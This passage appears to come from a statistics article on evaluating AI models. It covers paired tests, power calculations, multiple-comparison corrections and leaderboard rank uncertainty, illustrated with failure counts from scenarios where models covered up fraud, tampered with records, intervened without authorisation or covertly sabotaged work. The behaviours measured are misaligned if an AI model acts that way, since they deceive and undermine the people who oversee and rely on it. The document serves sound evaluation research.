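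The covariance can also be negative. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had nearly opposite results in the record-tampering and intervention scenarios. If many pairs of scenarios show this pattern, an unpaired analysis understates the uncertainty in the difference between two models.

### Shared failures and McNemar's test

Coding agents often fail at the same tasks. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents 280 chains of tasks from real software projects. Each chain has 20 programming requests, and the agent starts each request with the code as it left it after the previous one. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed 44 of the chains and all ten completed 46. If the agents had failed independently at their own rates, the expected numbers would be 0.2 and 0.3. When two agents both failed a chain, they first failed on the same request 45%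 of the time, compared with an expected 5% if the positions were independent.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant chains, those that exactly one of the two agents completed, because the others don't show which agent is better. If the agents are equally good, each discordant chain is like a fair coin toss. With *b* chains that only the first agent completed and *c* that only the second did, the exact p-value is the probability that *b* + *c* fair tosses split at least as unevenly as *b* to *c*.

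Claude Opus 5.5 completed 187 chains and Claude Opus 5 completed 170. On 59 chains only one of the two succeeded, Opus 5.5 on 38 and Opus 5 on 21. McNemar's test, which uses this pairing, gives a p-value of 0.036, while Fisher's test, which treats the results as unrelated samples, gives 0.16. Pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 4.1 to 2.7 points. Without pairing, the same reduction would take more than twice as many chains. Across all 45 pairs of agents, McNemar's test showed a significant difference for 26 and Fisher's for 20.

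The result for the two Opus models is still borderline. Some chains come from the same software project, and when Cuadron and Gupta allowed for that, the interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 11.9 points.

Deleting tasks that every model passes or every model fails, as evaluators sometimes suggest, spreads out the scores but doesn't help McNemar's test tell two models apart, because the test already ignores tasks on which both agree. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, by keeping only the 209 bugs on which the top 20 entries disagreed. The spread of scores among the top 30 grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the test separated no more neighbouring entries than before.

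McNemar's test needs one verdict per model on each scenario, and enough scenarios. With only five, the p-value is 0.0625 even if one model fails them all and the other passes them all. If there are several runs per scenario, the evaluator can instead analyse the difference in failure rates on each scenario. Small samples remain a problem. In simulated paired comparisons by Bowyer and colleagues, only the Bayesian intervals contained the true difference about as often as stated.

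### How many runs it takes

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, with independent runs in one scenario, the normal approximation gives the number of runs per model:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Separating a 10% failure rate from a 30% rate takes about 60 runs per model, and separating 5% from 10% takes about 430. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 had observed rates of 30% and 40%, which would take about 350 runs per model to separate. Fisher's test needs roughly 70 runs for the 10% and 30% rates and 470 for the 5% and 10% rates.

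With 20 runs per model, Fisher's test would detect a difference between failure rates of 10% and 30% only 24% of the time. An evaluator should therefore expect a non-significant result from such a small study, even when one model fails three times as often as the other.

For a paired comparison over many scenarios, Miller gives the number of scenarios needed to detect a difference δ:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + σ₁²/*K*₁ + σ₂²/*K*₂)/δ²

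Here ω² is the variance across scenarios of the true gap between the models, σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances of single runs within a scenario, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of runs per scenario. In the example with a constant 10-point gap, ω² is zero and 15 scenarios with 20 runs per model are enough. If the gap has a standard deviation of 15 points across scenarios, about 33 scenarios are needed. Giving each model its own scenarios would take about 78 per model.

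### Showing that two models are similar

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two models have the same failure rate. The interval for the difference between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 includes both zero and a gap of 36 points. Liu and colleagues make the same point about neighbouring leaderboard entries.

To show that two models have similar failure rates, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. Before collecting data, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Someone who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always make it wide enough to show equivalence. The usual procedure then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one of the hypothesis that the first model's rate is higher by at least the margin and one of the hypothesis that it is lower by at least the margin. If the data reject both hypotheses, the evaluator can conclude that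 the models are equivalent within that margin. This amounts to checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each had no failures in 20 runs, but the 90% Newcombe interval for the difference in their failure rates runs from −12 to 12 points. So even when neither model fails, 20 runs each are too few to show that their failure rates are within 10 points of each other. With 60 runs each and no failures, the interval would shrink to about ±4 points.

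The two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified provide a larger example. Each fixed 396 of the 500 bugs, including 378 that both fixed. Each therefore fixed 18 that the other didn't, which gives a 90% interval of −2 to 2 points for the difference between their rates. The entries would be equivalent with a margin of 3 points but not with a margin of 1. Entries with equal rates can still behave differently, as these two did on 36 bugs.

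Showing that two models are equivalent usually takes more runs than people expect. If both fail 30% of the time, showing that their failure rates are within 10 points of each other takes about 360 runs per model for 80% power. A developer replacing an old model may only need to show that the new one's failure rate isn't more than 10 points higher. This non-inferiority test uses only one of the two one-sided tests used for equivalence, and takes about 260 runs per model in the same case.

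## What changes when many models and behaviours are tested at once?

Thirteen models form 13 × 12/2 = 78 pairs, so testing them for ten behaviours allows 780 comparisons. A test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. If all the models were equally safe, 78 tests would produce up to four false findings on average and 780 tests up to 39, a problem statisticians call multiplicity.

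Comparing every pair of 13 models takes 78 tests. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^78, or 98%. The actual chance is lower because the tests overlap, with each model appearing in 12 pairs, and because Fisher's exact test gives false positives less often than the stated 5%. If all 13 models had the same true failure rate, at least one pair would differ significantly in about 45% of experiments at a failure rate of 50%, and in about 3% at a failure rate of 5%.

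### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a set, or family, of tests. Keeping it at 5% makes sense when a single false claim would do harm, for example when a report states that one company's model is more dangerous than another's.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings, with the share counted as zero when there are no findings. An evaluator looking for pairs of models to investigate further can usually accept a few false leads, and misses fewer real differences by controlling this rate than by controlling the chance of any false finding.

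### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 78 pairs, only p-values up to 0.05/78 = 0.00064 count as findings. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

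Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/78, the next with 0.05/77, then 0.05/76, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its limit and reports differences only for the pairs before it. The limits can rise because each reported difference leaves one fewer pair that could produce a false difference.

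The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, controls the false discovery rate. It uses the same sorted list, but the limit for the p-value in position *i* is *i* × 0.05/78. The evaluator finds the last p-value within its limit, then accepts that pair and every pair before it.

The table shows the fraud cover-up data at the points where the procedures part ways.

| Position in the list | Failures in 20 runs each | Fisher p | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
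|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 and 8 | 0.00043 | 0.00064 | 0.00102 | 0.019 |
| 32 | 13 and 2 | 0.00077 | 0.00064 | 0.00106 | 0.021 |
| 34 | 17 and 6 | 0.00106 | 0.00064 | 0.00111 | 0.022 |
| 36 | 13 and 3 | 0.0031 | 0.00064 | 0.00116 | 0.023 |
| 45 | 6 and 0 | 0.020 | 0.00064 | 0.00147 | 0.029 |
| 47 | 19 and 13 | 0.044 | 0.00064 | 0.00156 | 0.030 |

Without correction, 47 of the 78 pairs differ significantly. That number falls to 30 with Bonferroni, 34 with Holm and 45 with Benjamini–Hochberg. The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 (8 failures) and Claude Opus 4.8 (1 failure) remains significant with Benjamini–Hochberg but not with the other two corrections.

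Benjamini–Hochberg loses so few findings here because many of the differences are large, and each strong finding raises the limit for the weaker ones. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, which isn't certain for pairs that share models. Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter 2001 version works under any dependence. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/78, or about 4.9, and keeps 38 pairs.

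With a Bonferroni correction for 78 pairwise comparisons, a model with no failures in 20 runs can be distinguished only from models with at least 10 failures, compared with 5 in a single test. With 780 comparisons, the minimum is 12 failures. Keeping the same power also takes about 2.3 times as many runs for 78 comparisons and 3 times as many for 780. For example, distinguishing failure rates of 10% and 30% takes about 60 runs per model in a single test and about 140 with 78 comparisons.

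### Simultaneous intervals

Multiplicity also affects intervals. If 13 independent intervals each have exactly 95% coverage, the chance that all of them contain their true rates is only 51%. Simultaneous 95% intervals are made wider, so that all of them contain their true rates at least 95% of the time. This guarantee still holds for any models that readers single out after seeing the results.

The simplest way to build simultaneous confidence intervals is to apply a Bonferroni correction. For 13 models, each interval needs a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/13, or 99.6%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for Opus 4.6 then widens from 19%–64% to 13%–73%. For a model with no failures, the upper limit rises from 16.8% to 26.9%. Testing 13 models on ten behaviours requires 130 intervals, which raises that upper limit to 34.8%.

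In a pilot for *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents recover from failed tasks. They saved 12 failed tasks at the point of failure and ran three recovery actions 32 times from each: retrying, verifying the result, or replacing the agent. They then asked whether verifying was among the actions with the highest success rate. They could answer this for one of the 12 tasks when the intervals allowed for three actions per task, but for none when the intervals had to hold simultaneously for all 12 tasks and two scoring rules.

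The correction removed only one result, though. Under the more lenient scoring rule, all runs succeeded on two tasks and all failed on six. The three actions therefore tied on those eight tasks, and no interval could have shown that one was better.

In simulations, the team also measured how many runs a simultaneous bound needs to identify the best of three actions. For *m* actions with *n* runs each, the bound puts every success rate within this distance of the observed share:

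√(ln(2*m*/0.05)/(2*n*))

When the best action led by 40 percentage points, the method identified it 40.5% of the time with 64 runs per action and 97.9% of the time with 128. When the lead was 6 points, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs per action. This bound is cruder than Clopper–Pearson because it does not account for counts varying less when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. For 13 models with 20 runs each, it allows an error of 40 points in either direction.

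### The argument that pooling makes correction unnecessary

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object that these corrections guard against finding a difference between two groups that are exactly equal, when groups in social science almost never are. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong (a type S error) or badly misjudging its size (a type M error).

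They propose a multilevel model instead. A correction such as Bonferroni leaves the estimates where they are and widens the intervals, while partial pooling moves the estimates toward each other. It also narrows the intervals, but by less, so fewer differences stand out. For groups measured with equal precision, the number of standard errors between two estimates becomes

pooled *z* = unpooled *z* × 1/√(1 + σ²/τ²)

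Here σ² is the variance that chance adds to each estimate, and τ² is the variance of the true values. If the groups are nearly alike, τ² is small and almost no comparison remains significant.

Gelman and colleagues tested this on simulated results from coaching programmes in eight schools, where the true effects differed by much less than the measurement error. Across 1,000 simulations without pooling, 7% of the comparisons were significant, and only 63% of those had the right direction. With pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right direction. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of the simulations without pooling and 5% with it.

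When true differences are large, pooling can detect more of them than a correction for multiple comparisons. For average maths scores in US states, a multilevel model, which pools the estimates, showed more clear differences than a false discovery rate correction.

Gelman (2016), in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, simulates a more extreme case, with a million true effects that are on average half as large as the measurement error. Ordinary 95% intervals excluded zero in 7.4% of cases. Of these, 13.9% had the wrong direction, and the average estimate was more than four times the true effect. In a Bayesian analysis with the correct prior, only 62 intervals excluded zero, and the average size of those estimates was almost exactly right.

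*Bayesian estimation in multiple comparisons* (2025) also recommends multilevel models, on the grounds that corrections widen intervals mechanically and reduce power.

Luettgau and colleagues apply the argument to their HiBayES models, reasoning that one statistical model estimates all the parameters simultaneously. That reason is incomplete because the protection has to come from pooling. A regression with 13 unrelated failure rates also estimates them all at once, but it offers no protection.

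Some of it also comes from their rule for declaring a difference, which requires that two 95% intervals don't overlap. This is much stricter than an ordinary 5% test, so 78 such comparisons of equal models would give about 0.4 false findings on average instead of 3.9. The rule separates 42 pairs when applied to the Wilson intervals for the fraud cover-up data, without pooling.

### How much protection pooling gives in practice

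In the fraud cover-up data, chance accounts for only about 4% of the variance between models, so by the formula above, pooling reduces every *z* by 2%. To stay significant after pooling, a difference needs an unpooled *z* of 2.00 instead of 1.96, whereas Bonferroni over 78 pairs requires 3.41. In the unauthorised-intervention scenario, where the models are more alike, pooling raises the required *z* to 2.16. Pooling would be as strict as Bonferroni only if chance accounted for about two thirds of the variance.

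The formula assumes normal distributions, and with failure counts, pooling can even strengthen a claim that two models differ. The probability that Claude Opus 4.7, with 3 failures, has a higher failure rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6, with none, rises from 94.7% with uniform priors to 98.0% with the beta distribution fitted to all 13 models, which passes the usual 97.5% threshold. The probability rises because the fitted distribution makes rates very close to zero more likely for a model with no failures.

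A defender of pooling can reply that this conclusion is correct if failure rates do follow that distribution. On average, at most 2.5% of the claims that pass the threshold would then be wrong, however the evaluator selects them. This limits the share of wrong claims, so it is closer to controlling the false discovery rate than the family-wise error rate. An evaluator who makes 40 such claims could still easily have one wrong.

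The promise also depends on which models are assumed to form a group, as the covert-sabotage counts show. Kimi K2.6 had one case in 20 runs. With uniform priors, the probability that its rate is higher than that of a model with no cases is 76%. That probability is about 97% with a beta distribution fitted to all 12 models, and 56% when Gemini 3.1 Pro is left out of the fit. Including Gemini therefore makes Kimi's single case look like a real difference.

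Gelman accepts that Bayesian inferences generally have problems when the prior doesn't match the distribution of true effects. Reporting only the pairs above a probability threshold then makes these problems worse, because those pairs are more likely to be ones in which chance exaggerated the difference. In his simulations, a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior produces the same claims as a non-Bayesian one, with the same errors.

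Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested how well pooling protects against false findings on 201,600 simulated data sets. They compared 5, 10 or 20 groups, and gave some groups exactly equal averages so that they could count false findings. Stronger pooling led to fewer false findings but more missed differences. With weak to moderate pooling, even slightly unequal group sizes could push the family-wise error rate above 5%. In AI evaluations, group sizes can become unequal when, for example, evaluators discard trials in which the auditor malfunctioned.

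Ogle and colleagues simulated data that followed bell curves, so their exact error rates may not apply to failure counts. They recommend measuring the strength of pooling, on an index from 0 (no pooling) to 1 (complete pooling), before deciding whether to correct for multiple comparisons. The fraud cover-up data would score near 0, so an evaluator who wants a family-wise guarantee there should still use Holm's procedure.

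Pooling also becomes harder to justify as behaviours are added. Gelman and colleagues warn against treating 120 combinations of treatments, outcomes and types of people as one exchangeable group. The same warning applies to 130 combinations of models and behaviours, because there is little reason to expect models to falsify records and flatter users at similar rates.

### Comparisons that nobody counted

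Researchers need to know how many comparisons were made before they can correct for them, and published results often don't show this. Gelman and colleagues discuss a 2007 paper that reported that very attractive parents were more likely to have daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. The survey rated attractiveness on a five-point scale and ran in several waves, so the data allowed about 20 similar comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.0025, and the result is no longer significant. Gelman and colleagues consider a correction reasonable in this case because real differences in sex ratios are tiny.

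AI evaluators face the same problem when they choose a scenario because a model failed in it. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 drafts of a scenario, runs one model five times in each, and keeps the draft with the most failures. If the true failure rate is 10% in every draft, the chosen draft will show a failure rate of about 40% on average. Reporting only those five runs would make the risk look about four times as high as it is, and a confidence interval based on them wouldn't account for the other 19 drafts.

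Changing the definition of failure after reading transcripts has a similar effect. Each possible definition is another way for a difference to arise by chance, and a definition based on one model's transcripts will tend to fit that model's failures best.

The result of a comparison can also depend on which outcome is measured. In the scenario about removing a model's introspection, Kimi K2.6 had 1 case of covert sabotage and Opus 4.7 had none, which is too small a difference to distinguish them. On all unauthorised interventions, Kimi K2.6 had 11 and Opus 4.7 had 2 (p = 0.006). Lynch and colleagues report both outcomes, so readers can see the discrepancy. If a judge scores 30 independent behaviours and a report shows only the one with the largest difference, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level is as high as 79%.

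### Which rates a search for failures distorts

Lynch and colleagues state which models they used while revising their scenarios to produce failures. For the fraud cover-up, these were mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The researchers warn of "adverse selection", meaning that a model may have a low failure rate only because nobody found the version of the scenario in which it would fail.

Revising a scenario until one model fails often can make that model look much worse than another that is equally safe overall. Suppose models A and B each fail 50% of the time in half of all scenarios and 10% in the other half, but not necessarily in the same ones. Both have a generalised rate of 30%. If an evaluator revises a scenario until A fails often and then tests both models in it, A fails 50% of the time. B fails 30% of the time on average, because the evaluator learned nothing about B from the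 search.

If two models tend to fail in the same scenarios, searching for scenarios where one fails also inflates the other's rate. The search for the fraud cover-up scenario probably inflated Opus 4.5's rate the most among the 13 models. GPT-5.2 isn't in the table, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may share some of its weaknesses, which would inflate their rates too. The search focused less on models from other developers, so they may look better by comparison than they should. Gemini 3.5 Flash's clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a clean record for Opus 4.5 would have been.

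The researchers developed the introspection scenario by iterating mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This search probably inflated Gemini's rate of covert sabotage, which may partly explain why Gemini's rate was higher than Kimi K2.6's. The search is a weaker explanation for the gap between Gemini and Opus 4.5, which had no cases, because the researchers iterated against both.

Revisions can also lower a rate, as they did for Opus 4.5 in the scenario about leaking confidential information. The direction of the bias therefore depends on what the evaluator was trying to achieve with each revision, which readers can't tell from the final counts.

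### Fresh runs, held-out scenarios and preregistration

New runs remove the part of the bias that comes from chance. If the evaluator first chooses a scenario and a definition of failure, then leaves out the earlier runs, the new runs give an unbiased estimate of the fixed-scenario rate. In the example with 20 drafts, the average would fall from 40% back to 10%.

Fresh runs don't help if the scenario really does suit one model's weaknesses, because Model A would keep failing 50% of the time in the scenario chosen for it. To correct this, the evaluator needs held-out scenarios that are set aside before the search begins and not revised after any model's results are seen. Searching equally hard for each model's failures would make comparisons fairer, although all the rates would still be higher than in typical scenarios. Lynch and colleagues propose fixed, shared versions of their scenarios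 that don't favour any model family or developer.

Preregistration means writing down the plan before collecting the data. The plan should list the scenarios, the models, the number of runs, what counts as a failure, the rules for discarding invalid trials, the comparisons to be made, and the correction for multiple comparisons. Evaluators can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label anything they find as exploratory and confirm it with new data.

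Xu and colleagues did something similar in another part of their study. They had found that two batches of runs agreed less often on the best recovery actions when each batch contained more runs per action, because ties became rarer. Before collecting new data, they fixed 24 new planning tasks, the prompts, the scoring and the main comparison. Agreement fell again, from 40% with one run per action to 8% with four. For the pilot with 12 failed tasks, they decided in advance that they needed clear answers on at least three tasks. They got a clear answer on one, and described the pilot as a test of feasibility only.

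An evaluator can also make the correction less severe by leaving out unneeded comparisons. Comparing only Sonnet 4.6 with each of the other 12 models takes 12 tests instead of 78, which raises the Bonferroni limit from 0.00064 to 0.0042. Eight failures in 20 runs are then enough to separate a model from Sonnet 4.6, so Opus 4.6 would count as different. The evaluator has to choose Sonnet 4.6 as the reference before seeing the counts, because if it were chosen for its clean record, the correction would have to cover the omitted comparisons too.

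## How do leaderboards turn noise into rankings?

A leaderboard ranks models by score. With 20 runs per model, it produces an order even if all the models are equally safe, and readers then look for reasons why the first model beat the last.

### Ten identical models

Suppose ten models each fail 5% of the time, and an evaluator runs each one 20 times. A given model has a 36% chance of no failures, so the chance that at least one of the ten has none is 99%. The chance of three or more failures is 7.5% for a given model and 54% for at least one of the ten. A typical result would look like this:

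| Place | Models | Failures in 20 runs | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 4.2% |
| 5 to 7 | E, F, G | 1 | 5% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 5.0% |
| 8 and 9 | H, I | 2 | 10% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 5.8% |
| 10 | J | 3 | 15% | 5.2% to 36.0% | 6.5% |

A news story could accurately report that four models never misbehaved and that model J failed three times as often as the average. Readers would conclude that J is dangerous and A is safe, although both have the same true failure rate. The Wilson intervals for A and J overlap widely, but a table with only ranks and percentages would not show this.

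The last column comes from the beta-binomial method for pooling models. The ten counts vary only slightly more than they would by chance, so the method moves every estimate most of the way to 5%.

### The winner's curse

The top entry in a table is there partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky. People are more likely to select an option when they have overestimated it, which Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) call the winner's curse in *Inference on Winners*. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) points out that league tables overstate the units at the top and understate those at the bottom. In a safety table, the first model therefore looks safer than it is, and the last looks more dangerous than it is.

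The error grows with the number of models and shrinks with the number of runs. In the table below, every model has a true failure rate of 5%.

| Models | Runs per model | Average rate of the top entry | Average rate of the bottom entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1.4% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.1% | 13.4% |
| 30 | 20 | 0.0% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 2.0% | 8.6% |

Selecting a model because it ranked last also makes its confidence interval less reliable. If ten models all have a true failure rate of 5% and each is run 20 times, any model with three or more failures gets a 95% Wilson interval that starts above 5% and so misses the true rate. This happens in 7.5% of experiments for a model chosen in advance, but in 54% for whichever model comes last.

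When the models' true failure rates differ, the top-ranked model may also not be the safest. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) therefore measures the winner's curse in two ways, comparing the winner's published rate with its own true rate and with the true rate of the safest model. Suppose the winner shows no failures but has a true rate of 4%, while the safest model in the table has a true rate of 2%. The published 0% is 4 points too low by the first measure and 2 points too low by the second. Someone about to deploy the winner needs the first measure because it uses the true failure rate of the model they will deploy.

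Fresh runs remove the luck of the first batch, as they do for scenarios chosen for their failures. In a second batch, each of the ten identical models has one failure on average. The chance that A, B, C and D all have no failures again is under 2%, and there is a 66% chance that J does at least as well as A. If J's developer had changed its training between the batches, the expected fall in J's observed failure rate from 15% to 5% would make the change look successful.

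When models' true failure rates differ more, extreme scores fall back less toward the group average on a repeat test. In the unauthorised-intervention scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs, and its pooled estimate of 85% predicts about 17 in the next 20. In the fraud cover-up scenario, where the models differ much more, the pooled estimate for DeepSeek V4 again predicts between 19 and 20 failures.

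### Surgeons and schools

Governments published league tables of hospitals and schools long before anyone ranked language models. *League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) examined several, including New York State's table of deaths after heart bypass surgery. It looked at the first 17 of the 87 surgeons the state named. Each had done between 222 and 762 operations in three years, and most had lost between 1% and 5% of their patients.

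To test how far a ranking of 17 surgeons by death rate could be trusted, researchers simulated thousands of sets of plausible death rates from the data, ranked the surgeons in each set, and recorded the range of places each surgeon took. Those ranges were very wide. With separate estimates for each surgeon, the researchers could confidently place only five of the 17 in the top or bottom half of the table. With a multilevel model, they could place only two.

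Other researchers had noticed that 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other within a year. If the order had been random each year, about 50% would have moved. Those researchers took the movement as a sign that the state had adjusted badly for how ill the patients were, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought it was inevitable when people of broadly similar skill are ranked.

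Schools were no easier to separate. After adjusting exam results for pupils' earlier grades, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter estimated that about two thirds of all pairs of schools and colleges could not be told apart. They recommended using such rankings only to pick out a few institutions at the extremes for closer study. An evaluator could likewise run model J again before saying anything about it.

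Later studies of hospitals reached similar conclusions. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* found that the ranks of nine units fluctuated substantially over six years. Marshall and Spiegelhalter warn in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* that a table may give small institutions undeserved credit or blame, because small samples produce more extreme results. The same applies to models with unequal numbers of runs. A model with a 5% failure rate has a 60% chance of no failures in 10 runs but only a 13% chance in 40, so a developer can improve its odds of ranking first by allowing fewer tests.

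### How uncertain is a place?

A model's place is an estimate, so it can have a confidence interval too. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods*, construct one from the differences between pairs. If first place goes to the safest of *M* models, the limits are

best possible place = 1 + number of models that are clearly safer

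worst possible place = *M* − number of models that are clearly less safe

Deciding which models are "clearly" safer or less safe than another requires a correction for the number of comparisons. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) apply Holm's procedure twice for each model, once to the tests of whether other models are safer and once to the tests of whether they are less safe, and allow a 2.5% chance of error each time. The interval then contains any given model's true place at least 95% of the time. The table applies this method to the fraud cover-up data, using one-sided Fisher tests.

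| Models | Failures in 20 runs | Place by failure count | 95% interval for the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 to 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 3 | 1 to 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 to 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 5 | 1 to 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 7 | 3 to 11 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 8 and 9 | 6 to 13 |
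| GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 10 and 11 | 8 to 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 | 12 | 8 to 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 | 13 | 10 to 13 |

Six of the 13 models could be the safest, but the data still separate the top of the table from the bottom because the true rates differ widely. For the ten identical models, no test finds a difference, so every model's rank interval runs from 1 to 10.

These intervals are valid for a model the reader chose before seeing the table. A reader who picks a model after seeing the table needs simultaneous intervals, which are wider. *csranks* (2024), an R package, calculates both kinds. It can also produce a set of models that contains the best few with a chosen level of confidence.

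The bootstrap is a poor substitute, especially for models with no observed failures. Models A to D would share first place in every redraw and appear to have no uncertainty. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, bootstrap intervals for ranks contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were equally good, compared with 98% for the method above.

How informative a ranking is depends on what it compares. Mogstad and colleagues found that conclusions about which countries' pupils do best and worst in international tests were fairly robust. They could also rank the 50 most populous commuting zones in the United States by social mobility with some precision. The ranking became much less informative when they included all zones or looked at smaller neighbourhoods.

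### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known AI leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model *i* beats model *j* depends only on the difference between their abilities θ:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*))

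On the scale that the site displays, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the version they released. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. The paper acknowledges that several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

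To measure what a company could gain from this, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the best score among many variants, but the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another.

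LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. In its own simulation with identical models, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this advantage faded as new votes came in. It added that the intervals for Cohere's two identical copies overlap.

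The operator's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that a company that tests many variants may find one that really is better, and that benchmarks are partly meant to help it do so. Only the part of the winning score that comes from luck is therefore an error.

The two sides' figures are compatible. The intervals for the identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, as LMArena said, though it was enough to move a model four places. With errors of that size, a company that tested 27 identical copies and published the best score would gain about 22 points on average. LMArena's figure of an 11-point gain from 50 copies implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible with more votes.

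Simon Willison, who writes a blog about AI, found the operator's first reply disappointing because it didn't address the unpublished scores. Readers can't correct for 27 attempts if they see only one score. The problem would be worse in a safety test with 20 runs. A developer that privately tested ten versions of a model, each with a 5% failure rate, could publish a result with no failures 99% of the time.

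Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants. But if a model's votes predate its release, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. This method can miss some fragile rankings, but the recalculation confirms every change it finds.

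Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two models on Chatbot Arena, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. When an AI judge replaced the human voters, changing the top model required removing nine of 49,938 votes. The ranking was more robust on MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, where changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

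These are worst cases, because the researchers chose the votes that mattered most. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that 30 random changes to the votes barely affected the overall order. Under a stricter criterion, a lower-ranked model had to overtake a higher-ranked one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped, which took 13 times as many changes on average. The fragile first place is therefore best read as a tie between two models, and it doesn't show that the rest of the leaderboard is arbitrary.

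In a table based on 20 runs, a single verdict can change a model's rank. If the judge wrongly flags one of model A's runs, A drops from a tie for first place to a tie for fourth.

### Stable rankings with uncertain places

A ranking can be imprecise even if it stays the same when someone repeats part of the evaluation. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had AI judges score the same answers from ten models ten times, with random word choice turned off. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts between repetitions on two of the tests, but the same models always made up its top three and top five.

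Four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because the number of prompts was limited. Judging the same answers again can't reveal this source of uncertainty. Consistency varied widely between judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on one of the tests, but with either of two Claude Sonnet models as the judge, the top three or top five models changed in about half of the comparisons between repetitions.

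Buran and Čadek provide the best evidence that rankings can remain stable despite poor statistics. Standard methods understated the uncertainty, but their agent rankings barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995. This supports the overall order more than the order of close neighbours. In a table of 20 models, three pairs of neighbours could swap places and the rank correlation would still be above 0.995.

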